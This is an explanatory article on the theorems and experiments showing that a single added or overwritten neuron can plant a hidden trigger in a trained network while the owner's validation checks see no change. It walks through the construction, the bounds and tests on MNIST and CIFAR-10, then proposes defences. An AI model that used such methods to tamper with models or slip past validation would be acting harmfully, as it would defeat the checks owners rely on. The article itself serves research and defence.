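# The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks: the theorems of Tyukin, Higham, Bastounis, Woldegeorgis and Gorban

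## From correcting AI errors to the first stealth attack, 2017 to 2020

A stealth attack is a small change to the weights or structure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes the system give an answer of the attacker's choosing on one particular input, the trigger, while its answers on the owner's test data stay the same to within a set tolerance. Ivan Tyukin, Desmond Higham and Alexander Gorban gave the first definition and a first theorem in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020). With Alexander Bastounis and Eliyas Woldegeorgis, they then wrote *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, which proves that such changes succeed with high probability under stated conditions. It appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the IMA Journal of Applied Mathematics in 2023. Both papers address the practical question of how much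 a model's owner can learn about tampering by checking its answers on a list of test inputs.

Both papers are joint work, with Tyukin as first author. Gorban (1952 to September 2025) was a Siberian-born mathematician who became professor of applied mathematics at the University of Leicester in 2004. He and Tyukin developed the geometry of high-dimensional data that led to the attack.

The attacker needs access to the model itself. Tyukin and colleagues had in mind a disgruntled or corrupt member of a large software team. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin later described an untrustworthy team that supplies code to outside users, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. A contractor who trains a model for a client has the same access, and so does anyone who downloads a shared model, edits it and uploads the copy for others.

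### What the attacker changes

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights and biases. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron subtracts a threshold from its weighted sum and outputs the difference if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the threshold is high enough, the neuron outputs zero for most inputs and so doesn't affect the network's output on them.

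The early layers turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of n numbers called its feature vector. This vector is a point in an n-dimensional space, the latent space, and the later layers act as a rule that assigns an answer to every point. The 2020 analysis is set in this space, scaled so that all the feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1. It makes almost no assumptions about the rule, which may be a few layers or a whole system.

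The owner checks for tampering with a validation set, a secret, finite list of M inputs and the outputs that the untouched system gives on them. The owner runs the delivered model on these inputs and compares its outputs with those on the list.

A stealth attack edits a model after training, so an audit of the training data would not reveal it. Two better-known threats leave the trained model unchanged. In an adversarial example, the attacker alters the input. Bastounis and colleagues show an image classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a peacock, but labels it a scorpion after a change too slight for the eye to notice. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data, and the model learns the fault. Some artists use a tool called Nightshade, which imperceptibly changes their pictures to degrade any image generator that trains on them.

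### One point against millions

The mathematics behind stealth attacks began in work on correcting AI errors. Retraining a large AI system to remove a mistake takes time and computing power and can introduce new mistakes. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, looked for a quicker remedy. If a simple test could distinguish the situation in which the system errs from all those it handles well, one could override the system's answer in that situation and leave its other answers unchanged. The simplest such test is a plane in the latent space, with the error on one side and everything else on the other.

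If a thousand points are scattered over a two-dimensional disc, a randomly chosen one very probably lies among the others, and no straight line can separate it from all of them. Gorban and Tyukin proved that in high dimension the number of random points can grow exponentially with the dimension while, with probability close to 1, a plane can still separate each point from all the rest. The result holds for points spread evenly through a ball and for points in a cube with independent coordinates. In a 100-dimensional ball, 2.7 million evenly spread points all have this property with probability above 0.99. Equivalently, every point is a corner of the convex hull, the shape a skin stretched tightly around the cloud would take.

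The later survey by Bastounis and colleagues gives a more striking example, taken from an article by Gorban, Bogdan Grechuk and Tyukin in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*: 3 million random points in a ball of only 50 dimensions are all corners of their hull with probability above 0.99. The simple estimate of 2017 would have allowed about 470 points. The improvement comes from better counting. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, calculated that for two random points in the n-dimensional unit ball, the standard plane fails to cut the first off from the second with an average probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Three million points make about 9 trillion ordered pairs, and 2⁵¹ is about 2,250 trillion, so the chance of any failure is at most 0.004. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with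 optimal bounds*, put the limit for 50 dimensions at about 4.7 million points.

Parts of this were known. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi had shown that exponentially many random points in a ball can all lie on the boundary of their convex hull, and David Donoho and Jared Tanner found a similar effect for Gaussian data in 2009. Gorban and Tyukin added a way to find the plane without searching for it. After one centres and rescales the data, a plane perpendicular to the line from the centre to the chosen point is enough. This is a form of the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. A short formula gives the plane, and it became important for the attack because it can be applied without looking at the points on the other side.

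Real data do not fill a ball evenly, and Gorban and colleagues spent much of the 2018 paper weakening the assumption that they do. Their theorems hold for a wide class of distributions that satisfy a condition they call smeared absolute continuity, which means roughly that no region of exponentially small volume carries a large share of the probability. They also warn that the effective dimension of the data may be much lower than the number of coordinates. Feature vectors with thousands of entries can lie close to a surface of few dimensions, where planes separate points poorly. To account for this, they measure how often random pairs from the actual data fail to separate, then find the dimension at which an evenly filled ball or sphere would give the same rate. Later work develops this measure under the name intrinsic dimension.

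### Repair with a single neuron

Gorban and colleagues call the repair device a corrector. It should be simple, leave the system's existing skills intact, need no iterative training, and allow later repairs without undoing earlier ones. It consists of a classifier that recognises situations in which the system is likely to err and a new rule for what to answer in them. In the simplest case the classifier is one neuron, whose weights define the plane separating the faulty input from the other data. The neuron outputs zero for those data, and its nonzero output for the faulty input corrects the answer.

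The method worked on real systems. In a pedestrian detector for video, built on the convolutional network VGG-11, the Leicester group removed spurious errors in one step while leaving the detector's other answers almost unchanged. Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, report that a single plane can remove several false alarms at once, and that correctors can form a cascade, with each one repairing the system produced by the last. Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021), in *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, point out that a system with many errors needs more than single correctors. Research on correcting errors continued alongside the work on attacks, for example in *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024).

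The geometry that lets an added neuron correct an error also lets an attacker use one to override a correct answer. The neuron leaves the system's existing skills intact, which made it attractive for repair, but in an attack this also hides the tampering. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* states explicitly that the ability to correct an AI system also opens the possibility of attacking it.

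Someone repairing a model can consult the data on which it works well, but an attacker has never seen the validation set. If the attacker had seen it and could change a large part of the network, the attack would be easy, because a network with enough parameters can be retrained to fit any finite list of answers. Tyukin and colleagues therefore posed a harder problem, in which the attacker does not know the validation set and may alter only one element of the system.

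### The theorem of 2020

Here x' is the feature vector of the trigger, and (x, y) is the inner product of vectors x and y, the sum of the products of their coordinates. The altered system's output is the original output plus the output of one additional neuron. The attack succeeds if the output changes by at most a tolerance ε on every input in the validation set and shifts on the trigger by an amount Δ, which the attacker can choose to be as large as desired.

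Tyukin and colleagues give the neuron weights that point along x', so that up to a scale factor it computes (x, x') and compares the result with a threshold. For the trigger itself this score is (x', x') = ‖x'‖², the squared length of x'. Now fix a number γ between 0 and 1 and suppose that every validation point xᵢ scores lower than γ‖x'‖²:

(xᵢ, x') < γ‖x'‖² for i = 1, …, M.

The attacker sets the threshold halfway between γ‖x'‖² and ‖x'‖². With γ = 0.9, and in units of ‖x'‖², the validation points score below 0.9, the threshold is 0.95 and the trigger scores 1. Since every validation point scores below the threshold, a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, and the altered system matches the original exactly on these points. The tolerance ε can therefore be zero. The trigger exceeds the threshold by 0.05‖x'‖², and the attacker scales this excess to produce the shift Δ.

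Everything now hangs on how likely it is that all M validation points score below γ‖x'‖². The theorem supposes that x' is a random point, spread evenly over the unit ball, and the proof asks which positions of x' a given validation point y would spoil. They are those with (y, x') ≥ γ‖x'‖². Divide by γ, bring everything to one side and complete the square, and the condition becomes

‖x' − y/(2γ)‖ ≤ ‖y‖/(2γ).

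This describes a ball with its centre at y/(2γ) and radius ‖y‖/(2γ). Since y lies in the unit ball, the radius is at most 1/(2γ). The volume of an n-dimensional ball scales with the n-th power of its radius, so each validation point spoils at most a fraction (1/(2γ))ⁿ of the possible triggers. At worst the M spoiled regions do not overlap, in which case their volumes add up. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at least

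1 − M(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

The argument about spoiled balls comes from the 2018 paper on correctors, which uses it to bound the chance that a repair will interfere with existing skills. It needs γ above 1/2, because otherwise the bound on the radius is 1 or more and the estimate gives no information. A γ close to 1 shrinks the spoiled balls and raises the guaranteed chance of success, but it also narrows the gap on either side of the threshold, so the neuron has to amplify a smaller excess to produce the same shift.

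The strength of the guarantee comes almost entirely from the power of n. Halving the radius of a disc reduces its area to a quarter, while halving the radius of a 20-dimensional ball reduces its volume to about a millionth. For γ = 0.9 and a validation set of 2,500 inputs, the guarantee is as follows.

| Dimension n | Guaranteed chance of success, M = 2,500 | Validation inputs needed to lower the guarantee to one half |
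|---|---|---|
| 10 | none (the bound is negative) | about 180 |
| 15 | 0.63 | about 3,400 |
| 20 | 0.98 | about 64,000 |
| 50 | above 0.999999999 | about 3 trillion |

At n = 10 the volumes of the spoiled regions add up to seven times the volume of the whole ball, but the attack may still succeed because the regions may overlap heavily. At n = 20 the same 2,500 inputs give almost no protection.

### What the owner would need

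The probability in the theorem refers to the attacker's random choice of trigger. The theorem assumes nothing about the validation set except its size, M, so the owner gains nothing by choosing the inputs cleverly without knowing the trigger. The attacker's formula doesn't contain the validation data either. In the formal statement the attacker knows an upper limit on M, but uses it only to calculate the probability.

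Tyukin and colleagues concluded from this that such attacks are hard to spot unless the validation set is exponentially large, with about 2ⁿ inputs (the value that (2γ)ⁿ approaches as γ nears 1). The last column of the table shows how quickly this number becomes impractical. An owner with fewer inputs cannot keep the attacker's chance of success below one half, and even having more does not guarantee detection, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the attacker's chance of failure.

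The first half of the same paper shows that high dimension also favours the attacker in the case of adversarial examples. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so if the data of one class fill a ball fairly evenly and other classes begin just outside it, a small change to most of the data points is enough to get them misclassified. This result assumes that the data satisfy a version of smeared absolute continuity, which tightly clustered data do not. The theorem on stealth attacks makes no such assumption about the validation data.

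Tyukin and colleagues suggest that an owner can also treat a large Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a system's output changes with its input, as a sign of susceptibility to stealth attack. A sigmoid neuron's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 but never reaches exactly zero, so an attacker's neuron may need a very steep response to stay within a small tolerance on one side of the plane and still produce a large shift on the other. The researchers consider ReLU networks more vulnerable because an attacked one can match the original's outputs exactly on the validation set.

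The authors did not try to find the tightest possible probability bounds, and those they published in 2021 are considerably stronger. A more serious gap is that an attacker may be unable to produce the trigger. The theorem assumes that x' is drawn at random from the whole ball, but an attacker has to give the system an actual image or document, and there may be no input whose feature vector lies at or near x'.

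## The three theorems and what inevitable means, 2021 to 2024

*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* makes the attacker's ability to produce the trigger an explicit condition. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) posted the first version in June 2021. It had four authors, and its main text contained one theorem and a corollary. Bastounis joined for a later version. The published version by Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023) has three theorems. The journal received it in December 2022 and accepted it in October 2023, and the printed volume appeared in 2024.

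### The definition and what the attacker must know

In the paper's notation, a feature map Φ turns an input u into its feature vector Φ(u), and a decision part F turns that vector into an output. The attacker replaces F with an altered version Fₐ. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0 and a shift Δ > 0, the attack succeeds if

|F(Φ(u)) − Fₐ(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in the validation set, and

|F(Φ(u′)) − Fₐ(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ for a trigger u′ that the attacker knows and the owner does not.

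This definition doesn't depend on whether the system's answers are correct. The owner's list contains the original system's outputs, including its mistakes, so a corrector that fixed one error without changing any output on the list would also satisfy the definition. In a classifier, F is the score of a single class, and the attacker makes Δ large enough for that class to win. As in 2020, the theorems concern adding one neuron. With a ReLU neuron, ε can be 0 and the neuron's output on the trigger can equal Δ exactly.

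The attacker must be able to run Φ and change F, but all they need to know about the validation set is the radius R of a ball that contains all its feature vectors. The ball need not be the smallest possible. For example, if Φ ends in a layer of sigmoid neurons, every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, so R = √n is enough. Overestimating R has a drawback, because the theorems measure distances as fractions of R. If R is twice as large as necessary, a trigger at the edge of the real data counts as only halfway out. The size of the validation set, M, affects only the odds of success, and the 2023 definition no longer requires the attacker to know even an upper limit on it.

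The reachability condition is more demanding. The attacker picks a random point x at distance δR from the centre of the ball, with δ between 0 and 1, and needs a real input whose feature vector lies within αδR of x. An α of 0.1 allows the feature vector to miss x by up to a tenth of x's distance from the centre. Since the direction is random, such an input must exist for every point on the sphere of radius δR.

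Many networks fail this condition in its plain form. A layer of ReLU neurons never outputs a negative number, so no input comes near the parts of the sphere where some coordinates are strongly negative. Tyukin and his colleagues address this by using fewer dimensions. If Φ is differentiable around some input, small changes to that input can bring the output as close as desired to any point of a small enough sphere. This sphere lies in a space with as many dimensions as Φ has independent directions of change at that input, and the n in the theorems then counts only those directions.

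### Theorem 1: a trigger anywhere in the ball

A trigger outside the ball always works, because a plane can separate it from the validation data. In units of R, the trigger's feature vector x′ is longer than 1 and every validation vector xᵢ has length at most 1, so (xᵢ, x′) is at most ‖x′‖, which is less than (x′, x′) = ‖x′‖². Theorem 1 covers the harder case of a trigger inside the ball.

Suppose first that the attacker hits the chosen point exactly, so that α = 0 and x′ = x. A validation point xᵢ spoils the attack if (xᵢ, x′) ≥ γ‖x′‖², where γ sets the safety margin. The inner product (xᵢ, x′) is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Since x′ has length δ and xᵢ has length at most 1, xᵢ can spoil the attack only if that cosine is at least γδ. The directions of x′ for which xᵢ spoils the attack therefore lie within an angle of arccos(γδ) from xᵢ,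 in a spherical cap like the region around a pole on a globe.

The chance that a random direction falls in a given cap is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. As with the spoiled balls of 2020, the shares of the M caps at worst add up (the union bound), so the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 minus M times that share. A standard estimate of the cap's area turns this into

1 − M/(2√π) · Γ(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1/2) · 1/(γδ) · (1 − (γδ)²)^((n−1)/2).

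Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ratio of the two gammas is close to √(2/n), so the final power does most of the work. For M = 2,500 and α = 0, the formula gives these guarantees ("empty" marks a negative bound, which carries no information):

| γδ | Angle from centre to edge of cap | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73° | empty | empty | empty | 0.98 |
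| 0.6 | 53° | empty | 0.996 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.80 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |
| 0.99 | 8° | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 |

As in 2020, all the randomness is the attacker's, so the result holds for any fixed list whose feature vectors lie in the ball. Replacing the list with fresh inputs every month doesn't escape the theorem, provided the owner chooses them without knowledge of the trigger; M simply becomes the number of inputs ever checked. Ordinary use works the same way. At n = 10 and γδ = 0.99, a user's input inside the ball has at most about a 3 in a billion chance of setting off the neuron, unless it resembles the trigger. (Inputs close enough to the trigger do set it off, with a smaller shift.)

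The 2020 bound of Tyukin and colleagues could never exceed 1 − M/2ⁿ, because it allowed each of the M validation points to spoil a ball of radius at least one half. With 2,500 inputs in 10 dimensions, that ceiling is below zero. But the caps shrink to nothing as γδ approaches 1. For the same 2,500 inputs in 10 dimensions, the chance of failure at γδ = 0.99 is about 7 in a million. For any M and n, an attacker who can reach the edge of the ball accurately enough can make the chance of failure as low as desired.

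High dimension is therefore not necessary, but it lets the attack work with smaller weights and less precision. For a given shift Δ, the neuron's weights grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes them ten times larger. In two dimensions, a 99% guarantee against 2,500 validation inputs would require γδ to lie within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. The weights would be about a billion times those at γ = 0.9, and the attacker would have to match the chosen direction to within a thousandth of a degree. Standard 32-bit arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, could not represent the gap between the trigger's score and the threshold. Tyukin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect of numerical precision.

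### Theorem 2: a trigger near a chosen input

An attacker may prefer a trigger that passes for ordinary data, since one from an arbitrary place in the latent space may not look like anything recognizable. In Theorem 2 the attacker starts from a target, such as a photograph, and needs a trigger whose feature vector lies at distance δR from the target's. The proof moves the origin of the latent space to the target's feature vector and applies Theorem 1 to the shifted system, so the bound is the same. R is now the radius of a ball around the target that contains all the validation points, and may be up to twice as large as before.

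The target is at the new origin, where its score is zero, so a ReLU neuron never changes the system's answer to it. The owner could have that photograph on the validation list and see nothing wrong.

δ must be small for the trigger to resemble the target, and a small δ makes the dimension matter again. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, then γδ = 0.3, which corresponds to a cap that extends about 73° from its centre. In three dimensions, this cap covers 35% of the sphere. In 200 dimensions it covers less than a hundred-thousandth, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. For M = 2,500, the bound gives no information at n = 100, but it reaches 0.76 at n = 150 and 0.98 at n = 200.

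The required number of dimensions grows roughly as 1/δ². At γδ = 0.3 the attacker needs 136 dimensions for an even chance, but with the trigger ten times closer to the target, the attacker needs about 14,000. This weakens the paper's answer to the reachability problem. The argument from differentiability shows that there are reachable spheres around an input, but they may be tiny, and the bound for a tiny sphere is uninformative unless n is enormous. One can only find out by trying whether a given network has a large enough reachable sphere in enough dimensions.

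The guarantee depends just as much on the trigger's accuracy. The trigger's feature vector may point in a slightly different direction from x, so every cap must be larger, extending arccos(γ(1 − α)δ) + arcsin α from its centre. With γδ = 0.3, an error of α = 0.05 widens this angle from 72.5° to 76.3°. In 200 dimensions, this reduces the guarantee from 0.98 to about 0.1.

"Near" here means close only in the latent space. The theory uses no measure of distance between the inputs themselves, so it doesn't guarantee that a person would find the trigger and the target similar.

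### Theorem 3: few directions and random validation data

Theorems 1 and 2 hold even for a worst-case validation set. In practice, an owner is more likely to validate on a sample of ordinary data, and Theorem 3 shows how much this helps the attacker. The theorem also restricts the attacker to changing the target's feature vector along only n_p of the n available directions. One reason is that some systems use sparse features, most of which are zero for any given input, so a trigger that changed all of them would stand out.

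The theorem assumes that the feature vectors of the target and the validation inputs all lie in a ball of radius R/2, and that the validation inputs are random. A non-degeneracy condition limits how tightly the data may cluster by requiring that the probability of a validation point falling in any given ball of radius r is at most C(2r/R)ⁿ, for some constant C. Points spread evenly through the data ball satisfy this with C = 1, while C = 100 allows the data to be up to a hundred times denser than that in places.

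The attack can now fail in two ways. The attacker may draw a direction from the target towards the centre of the data, so the plane leaves much of the data on the trigger's side. Even with a good direction, where the plane cuts off only a small piece of the data ball, a validation point may fall in that piece. In high dimension, most random directions are almost perpendicular to the line from the target to the centre. With γδ = 0.3 and a perpendicular direction, the plane passes 0.6 of the way from the centre of the data ball to its surface. The piece beyond the plane fits inside a ball of 0.8 times the radius, so for n = 200 and C = 100 a validation point falls there with probability at most 100 × 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

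M multiplies only this second, minute risk. The risk of a bad direction stays outside the multiplication, whereas in Theorems 1 and 2 M multiplies the whole chance of failure. Tyukin and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound for n = n_p = 200, γ = 0.9, δ = 1/3, M = 2,500 and C = 100:

| Relative error α | Guarantee for any validation set (Theorems 1 and 2) | Guarantee for random validation data (Theorem 3) |
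|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | −17.0 (empty) | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | −161.9 (empty) | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | −703.2 (empty) | 0.148 |

They call this effect concentrational collapse. A validation set that looks large by the worst-case bound is small when its members are random. The supplement to the 2021 version already had a form of the result, but that form required the target to be random as well.

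The attacker also retains a fair chance with very few directions. With n_p = 5, n = 200 and α = 0.10, the guaranteed chance of success is 0.565, whereas the worst-case formula for five dimensions gives −929. Making the validation set a hundred times larger, at 250,000 inputs, would lower the guarantee only to about 0.53. The main obstacle for the attacker is that a random direction in only five dimensions fairly often points towards the centre of the data.

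These figures depend heavily on the non-degeneracy condition, which is much stronger than it looks. For n = 200 and C = 100, no ball with 0.8 times the radius of the data ball may contain more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the probability. Real feature vectors often lie near a surface of few dimensions, so they are unlikely to be this spread out. If some neurons in a ReLU layer output exactly zero for a sizeable share of inputs, the condition fails for every C. One would then have to apply the theorem to a smaller set of dimensions through which the data do spread. With γδ = 0.3 and the same M and C, that set must have at least 56 dimensions, even for an attacker with perfect aim.

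### What "inevitable" and "undetectable" mean

Research on adversarial examples uses "inevitability" in a technical sense. Bastounis and colleagues define it as the question of whether, for a typical input, a small change that alters the classification exists with high probability. They distinguish it from computability, the question of whether anyone can find that change in practice, and note that rigorous results of either kind need assumptions. In the abstract of a talk, Higham asks whether AI tools are inevitably vulnerable "under reasonable assumptions".

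The theorems on stealth attacks show inevitability in this conditional sense, and the paper's conclusion puts the word in quotation marks. The proofs are constructive because they specify the neuron, but they don't settle computability because they assume a procedure that always returns an input with the desired feature vector.

Given reachability and sufficient accuracy, the theorems establish that no fixed list of test inputs of practical size can rule out a stealth attack. For any such list, almost every trigger escapes detection. But no trigger escapes every list, because a list that contains the trigger exposes the attack.

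The required length of the list depends on the attacker's constraints. If the trigger must stay near a target, with γδ = 0.3 in 200 dimensions, about 63,000 inputs lower the attacker's worst-case guarantee to one half, and many companies could run that many. At γδ = 0.6, it takes about 2 × 10²⁰ inputs. Even a list that long would not make the owner safe, and with random validation data Theorem 3 may guarantee the attacker a much better chance.

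"Undetectable" also has a narrow meaning. Tyukin and colleagues describe attacks with ε = 0 as "completely undetectable on V", where V is the validation set. An owner with a clean copy of the model could still find the change by comparing the weights. Without a clean copy, the owner might notice unusually large weights, or read the new neuron's direction from its weights and choose test inputs along it. The theorems don't cover inputs chosen this way, because they would no longer be independent of the trigger. Cryptographers use a much stronger definition of undetectability, in which no efficient test of any kind can tell the altered model from an honest one.

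The theorems also don't show that every deployed system meets their conditions, or that anyone will attack one. Nor do they prove the claim in the paper's abstract that an attacker need only change the weights and bias of a single existing neuron. The proofs cover attacks that add a neuron. A one-neuron attack removes the old neuron's contribution, so the network's answers on the validation set stay the same only if it could do without that neuron. Tyukin and colleagues expected large networks to have plenty of such redundant neurons, but they gave no conditions under which one must exist. They relied on experiments with trained image classifiers to support the one-neuron claim.

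## Tests on image classifiers and the proposed defences

Tyukin and colleagues tested the attacks on two small image classifiers of a standard design, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. They planted a neuron in two ways. The first added a ReLU neuron and left the rest of the network unchanged, which is the case the theorems cover. The second, the one-neuron attack, overwrote an existing neuron and, in these tests, also reset its outgoing connections so that it pushed the output only towards the attacker's chosen class. Every attack was of the kind in Theorem 2, with a trigger near a chosen target image in the latent space.

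### Digits and photographs

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels long used as a first test for classifiers. The researchers used 10,000 of them, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. They used 25 of the test images to estimate R, the radius of the ball that should contain the data, and kept the other 2,475 as the secret validation set. The network computes 200 features for each image, but many are zero for any given image. The attacker used only the features that were active for the target, between 109 and 128 of them.

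With γ = 0.9 and δ = 1/3, the added neuron worked in all 20 trials. It output exactly zero on every validation image and gave the desired response to the trigger. The overwritten neuron worked in 17 of 20.

The researchers then restricted the attacker to between 32 and 39 directions in the latent space, and the successes fell to 10 and 8. They fell because the geometry had become less favourable, even though the attacks were aimed more accurately. The relative error α never exceeded 0.12 and was below 0.02 in 11 trials, whereas in the first 20 trials it had ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. With γδ = 0.3 in 35 dimensions, however, a single validation image can rule out about 4% of the possible directions. Doubling δ to 2/3 reduces that share to about 0.005%, and with this change the successes returned to 20 and 17.

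| Network | Directions open to the attacker | δ | Added neuron | Overwritten neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 109 to 128 | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| MNIST | 32 to 39 | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| MNIST | 30 to 39 | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 9 | 1/2 | 13 of 20 | no rate given |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The researchers trained a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, which classified 87.56% of the test images correctly, while the best networks of the time reached over 99%. For validation, they used 1,000 images drawn at random from the training data. They darkened the target images to 70% of their original brightness, which they say makes the attacker's task harder.

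This network has 128 features, but on average only about nine were active for any one image. In nine dimensions, each validation image can rule out nearly a tenth of the directions, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing against 1,000 images, even with perfect aim. The added neuron still worked in 13 of 20 trials. In the other seven, at least one validation image activated it. With so few trials, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

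The triggers for the MNIST network resembled their targets, but a person comparing the two would notice the change. For the CIFAR-10 network, the trigger and the target looked very similar, although their feature vectors were far apart. The researchers suggest that a change may be harder to see in three colour channels than in one.

Tyukin and colleagues also showed the 20 MNIST triggers to the untouched networks. In their listed results, the networks classified 14 of them as the same digit as the target. Most of the triggers were therefore harmless without the planted neuron, unlike adversarial examples, which fool the original model. The other six would have caused an error anyway, though not necessarily the one the attacker wanted.

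### Why a network can spare a neuron

A one-neuron attack depends on finding a redundant neuron. To see how common these are, Tyukin and colleagues removed the 128 neurons in one late layer of the CIFAR-10 network, one at a time. For 85 of them, removal did not change the network's performance on the validation set. Removing any one of the other 43 changed fewer than 3% of the responses, and usually fewer than 1%. Removing all 85 together could still affect performance, since one neuron may be expendable only because another does the same work.

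The researchers attribute this slack to over-parameterization, meaning that the network has many more neurons and weights than its task requires. They tested this on MNIST by varying the width of the layer under attack. For each of five widths (400, 100, 75, 25 and 10 neurons), they trained 100 networks from different random starting points, then removed from each network the neuron they judged most expendable. The removal left the output on the validation set unchanged in over 90% of the networks with 400 neurons and over 60% of those with 10.

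Tolerating a few mismatches leaves the owner worse off. If the owner had accepted different answers on just under 0.3% of the list, about seven of the 2,475 images, the removal would have gone unnoticed in every network with 100 or 400 neurons. The narrow networks were more fragile, and removals that affected them tended to do more damage. The tests on these 500 networks measured only how often an attacker could find room for a planted neuron. The researchers did not carry out a full attack on each one.

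A one-neuron attack may also leave a trace that an added neuron does not. If the old neuron fired on a validation image, even faintly, overwriting it removes its contribution, which may shift the scores slightly without changing any class labels. An owner who records exact scores therefore has a better chance of noticing the attack than one who records only labels.

No theorem guarantees that a network has a redundant neuron, so how far these results extend to other networks has to be tested. Some evidence comes from a later paper, *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), in which Sutton, Zhou and colleagues overwrote single units in standard pretrained models, including the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. A unit that responds to a secret image can serve as a hidden mark that lets owners recognise a stolen copy of their model. In the main tests, which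 used 40 or 50 randomly drawn units per layer, no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the secret one. This is a lower standard than no response at all on a validation set, but these networks are much larger than the ones in the 2023 experiments.

### Attacks that outperformed the bounds

The MNIST attacks worked much better than Theorems 1 and 2 suggest. With γδ = 0.3, these theorems apply only if α is below about 0.231, and only three of the first 20 trials met that condition. The first trial had the smallest error, 0.179, but Tyukin and colleagues concede in their appendix that even there the bound is negative for any validation set of more than ten images.

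Perfect aim would not have rescued the guarantee. The appendix calculates that with α = 0, one validation image could spoil a share of 4.918 × 10⁻⁴ of the directions in the first trial. For 2,475 images the bound is then

1 − 2,475 × 4.918 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1 − 1.22 = −0.22.

Some of the other trials had more dimensions and would have had a modest guarantee with perfect aim, but the real errors were too large. The theorems do better in the trials with few directions and δ = 2/3. There the bound is positive in four of the 20 trials, and in the best of them it is a little over one half. All 20 attacks succeeded. (Even these four guarantees assume that R, estimated from 25 images, was large enough for the other 2,475.)

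Much of the gap probably comes from the way the proof treats a miss. The neuron's weights point along the trigger's actual feature vector, not the one the attacker aimed for, so a miss matters only if it tilts the trigger towards a validation point. The proof has to allow for the worst tilt every time, but in practice the error comes from the network and the search, which have no connection with the owner's validation points. The proof also ignores any overlap between the spoiled regions, which is probably large because images of the same digit are likely to have similar feature vectors.

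Theorem 3, which assumes random validation data, may explain part of the success. The researchers drew their validation images from ordinary data, but they did not test whether the feature vectors were spread out enough to satisfy the theorem's non-degeneracy condition. The vectors almost certainly did not satisfy it in the full 200 dimensions, because so many features are exactly zero. Even if the data had been spread perfectly evenly through the 112 active features of the first trial, the minimum chance of success guaranteed by Theorem 3 would have been less than one in three.

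The paper describes the MNIST results as consistent with the theorems. The overall pattern does fit them, since the attack did worse with fewer dimensions and better with a larger δ. But any success rate is consistent with a negative lower bound, so the experiments are better read as separate evidence that the attack can work where the theorems do not guarantee success.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments also treated pixels as real numbers, whereas an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding would move the trigger's feature vector slightly. Many triggers would probably still work, because nearby inputs also set off the neuron, but the researchers do not report testing this. They also did not study weights stored at low numerical precision, which alone is unlikely to be much of a defence. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents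 an attack on quantized models, which store their weights in only a few bits. The attack changes a single bit to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

### Four defences

Tyukin and colleagues end with four proposals for protecting a model, none of which they tested as a defence.

The first defence is to make the vulnerable layers narrower. The bounds improve exponentially for the attacker as the dimension of the latent space grows, so an owner could reduce that dimension, for example by converting a wide trained network into an equivalent narrower, deeper one. Sutton and colleagues also found that layers with too few dimensions can make a planted unit unreliable. But in the MNIST tests the attacker overcame the loss of dimensions by moving the trigger further from the target, and on CIFAR-10 about nine active features were still enough for 13 successes.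 A narrow layer may therefore mainly force the attacker to accept a less natural-looking trigger.

Pruning, the second proposal, removes redundant neurons so that an attacker has none to overwrite. It does not stop an attacker from adding a neuron, and the tests of different widths suggest that even very small layers often contain a redundant one. Pruning might also catch an attack that has already happened, because a planted neuron that is silent on all ordinary data looks useless. However, Sutton and colleagues found that their planted units survived standard pruning, which removes small weights, with little loss of response. They acknowledge that an owner could prune a completely silent unit, but a planted function is much harder to remove without damaging the model if it shares a neuron that the model uses for its ordinary task.

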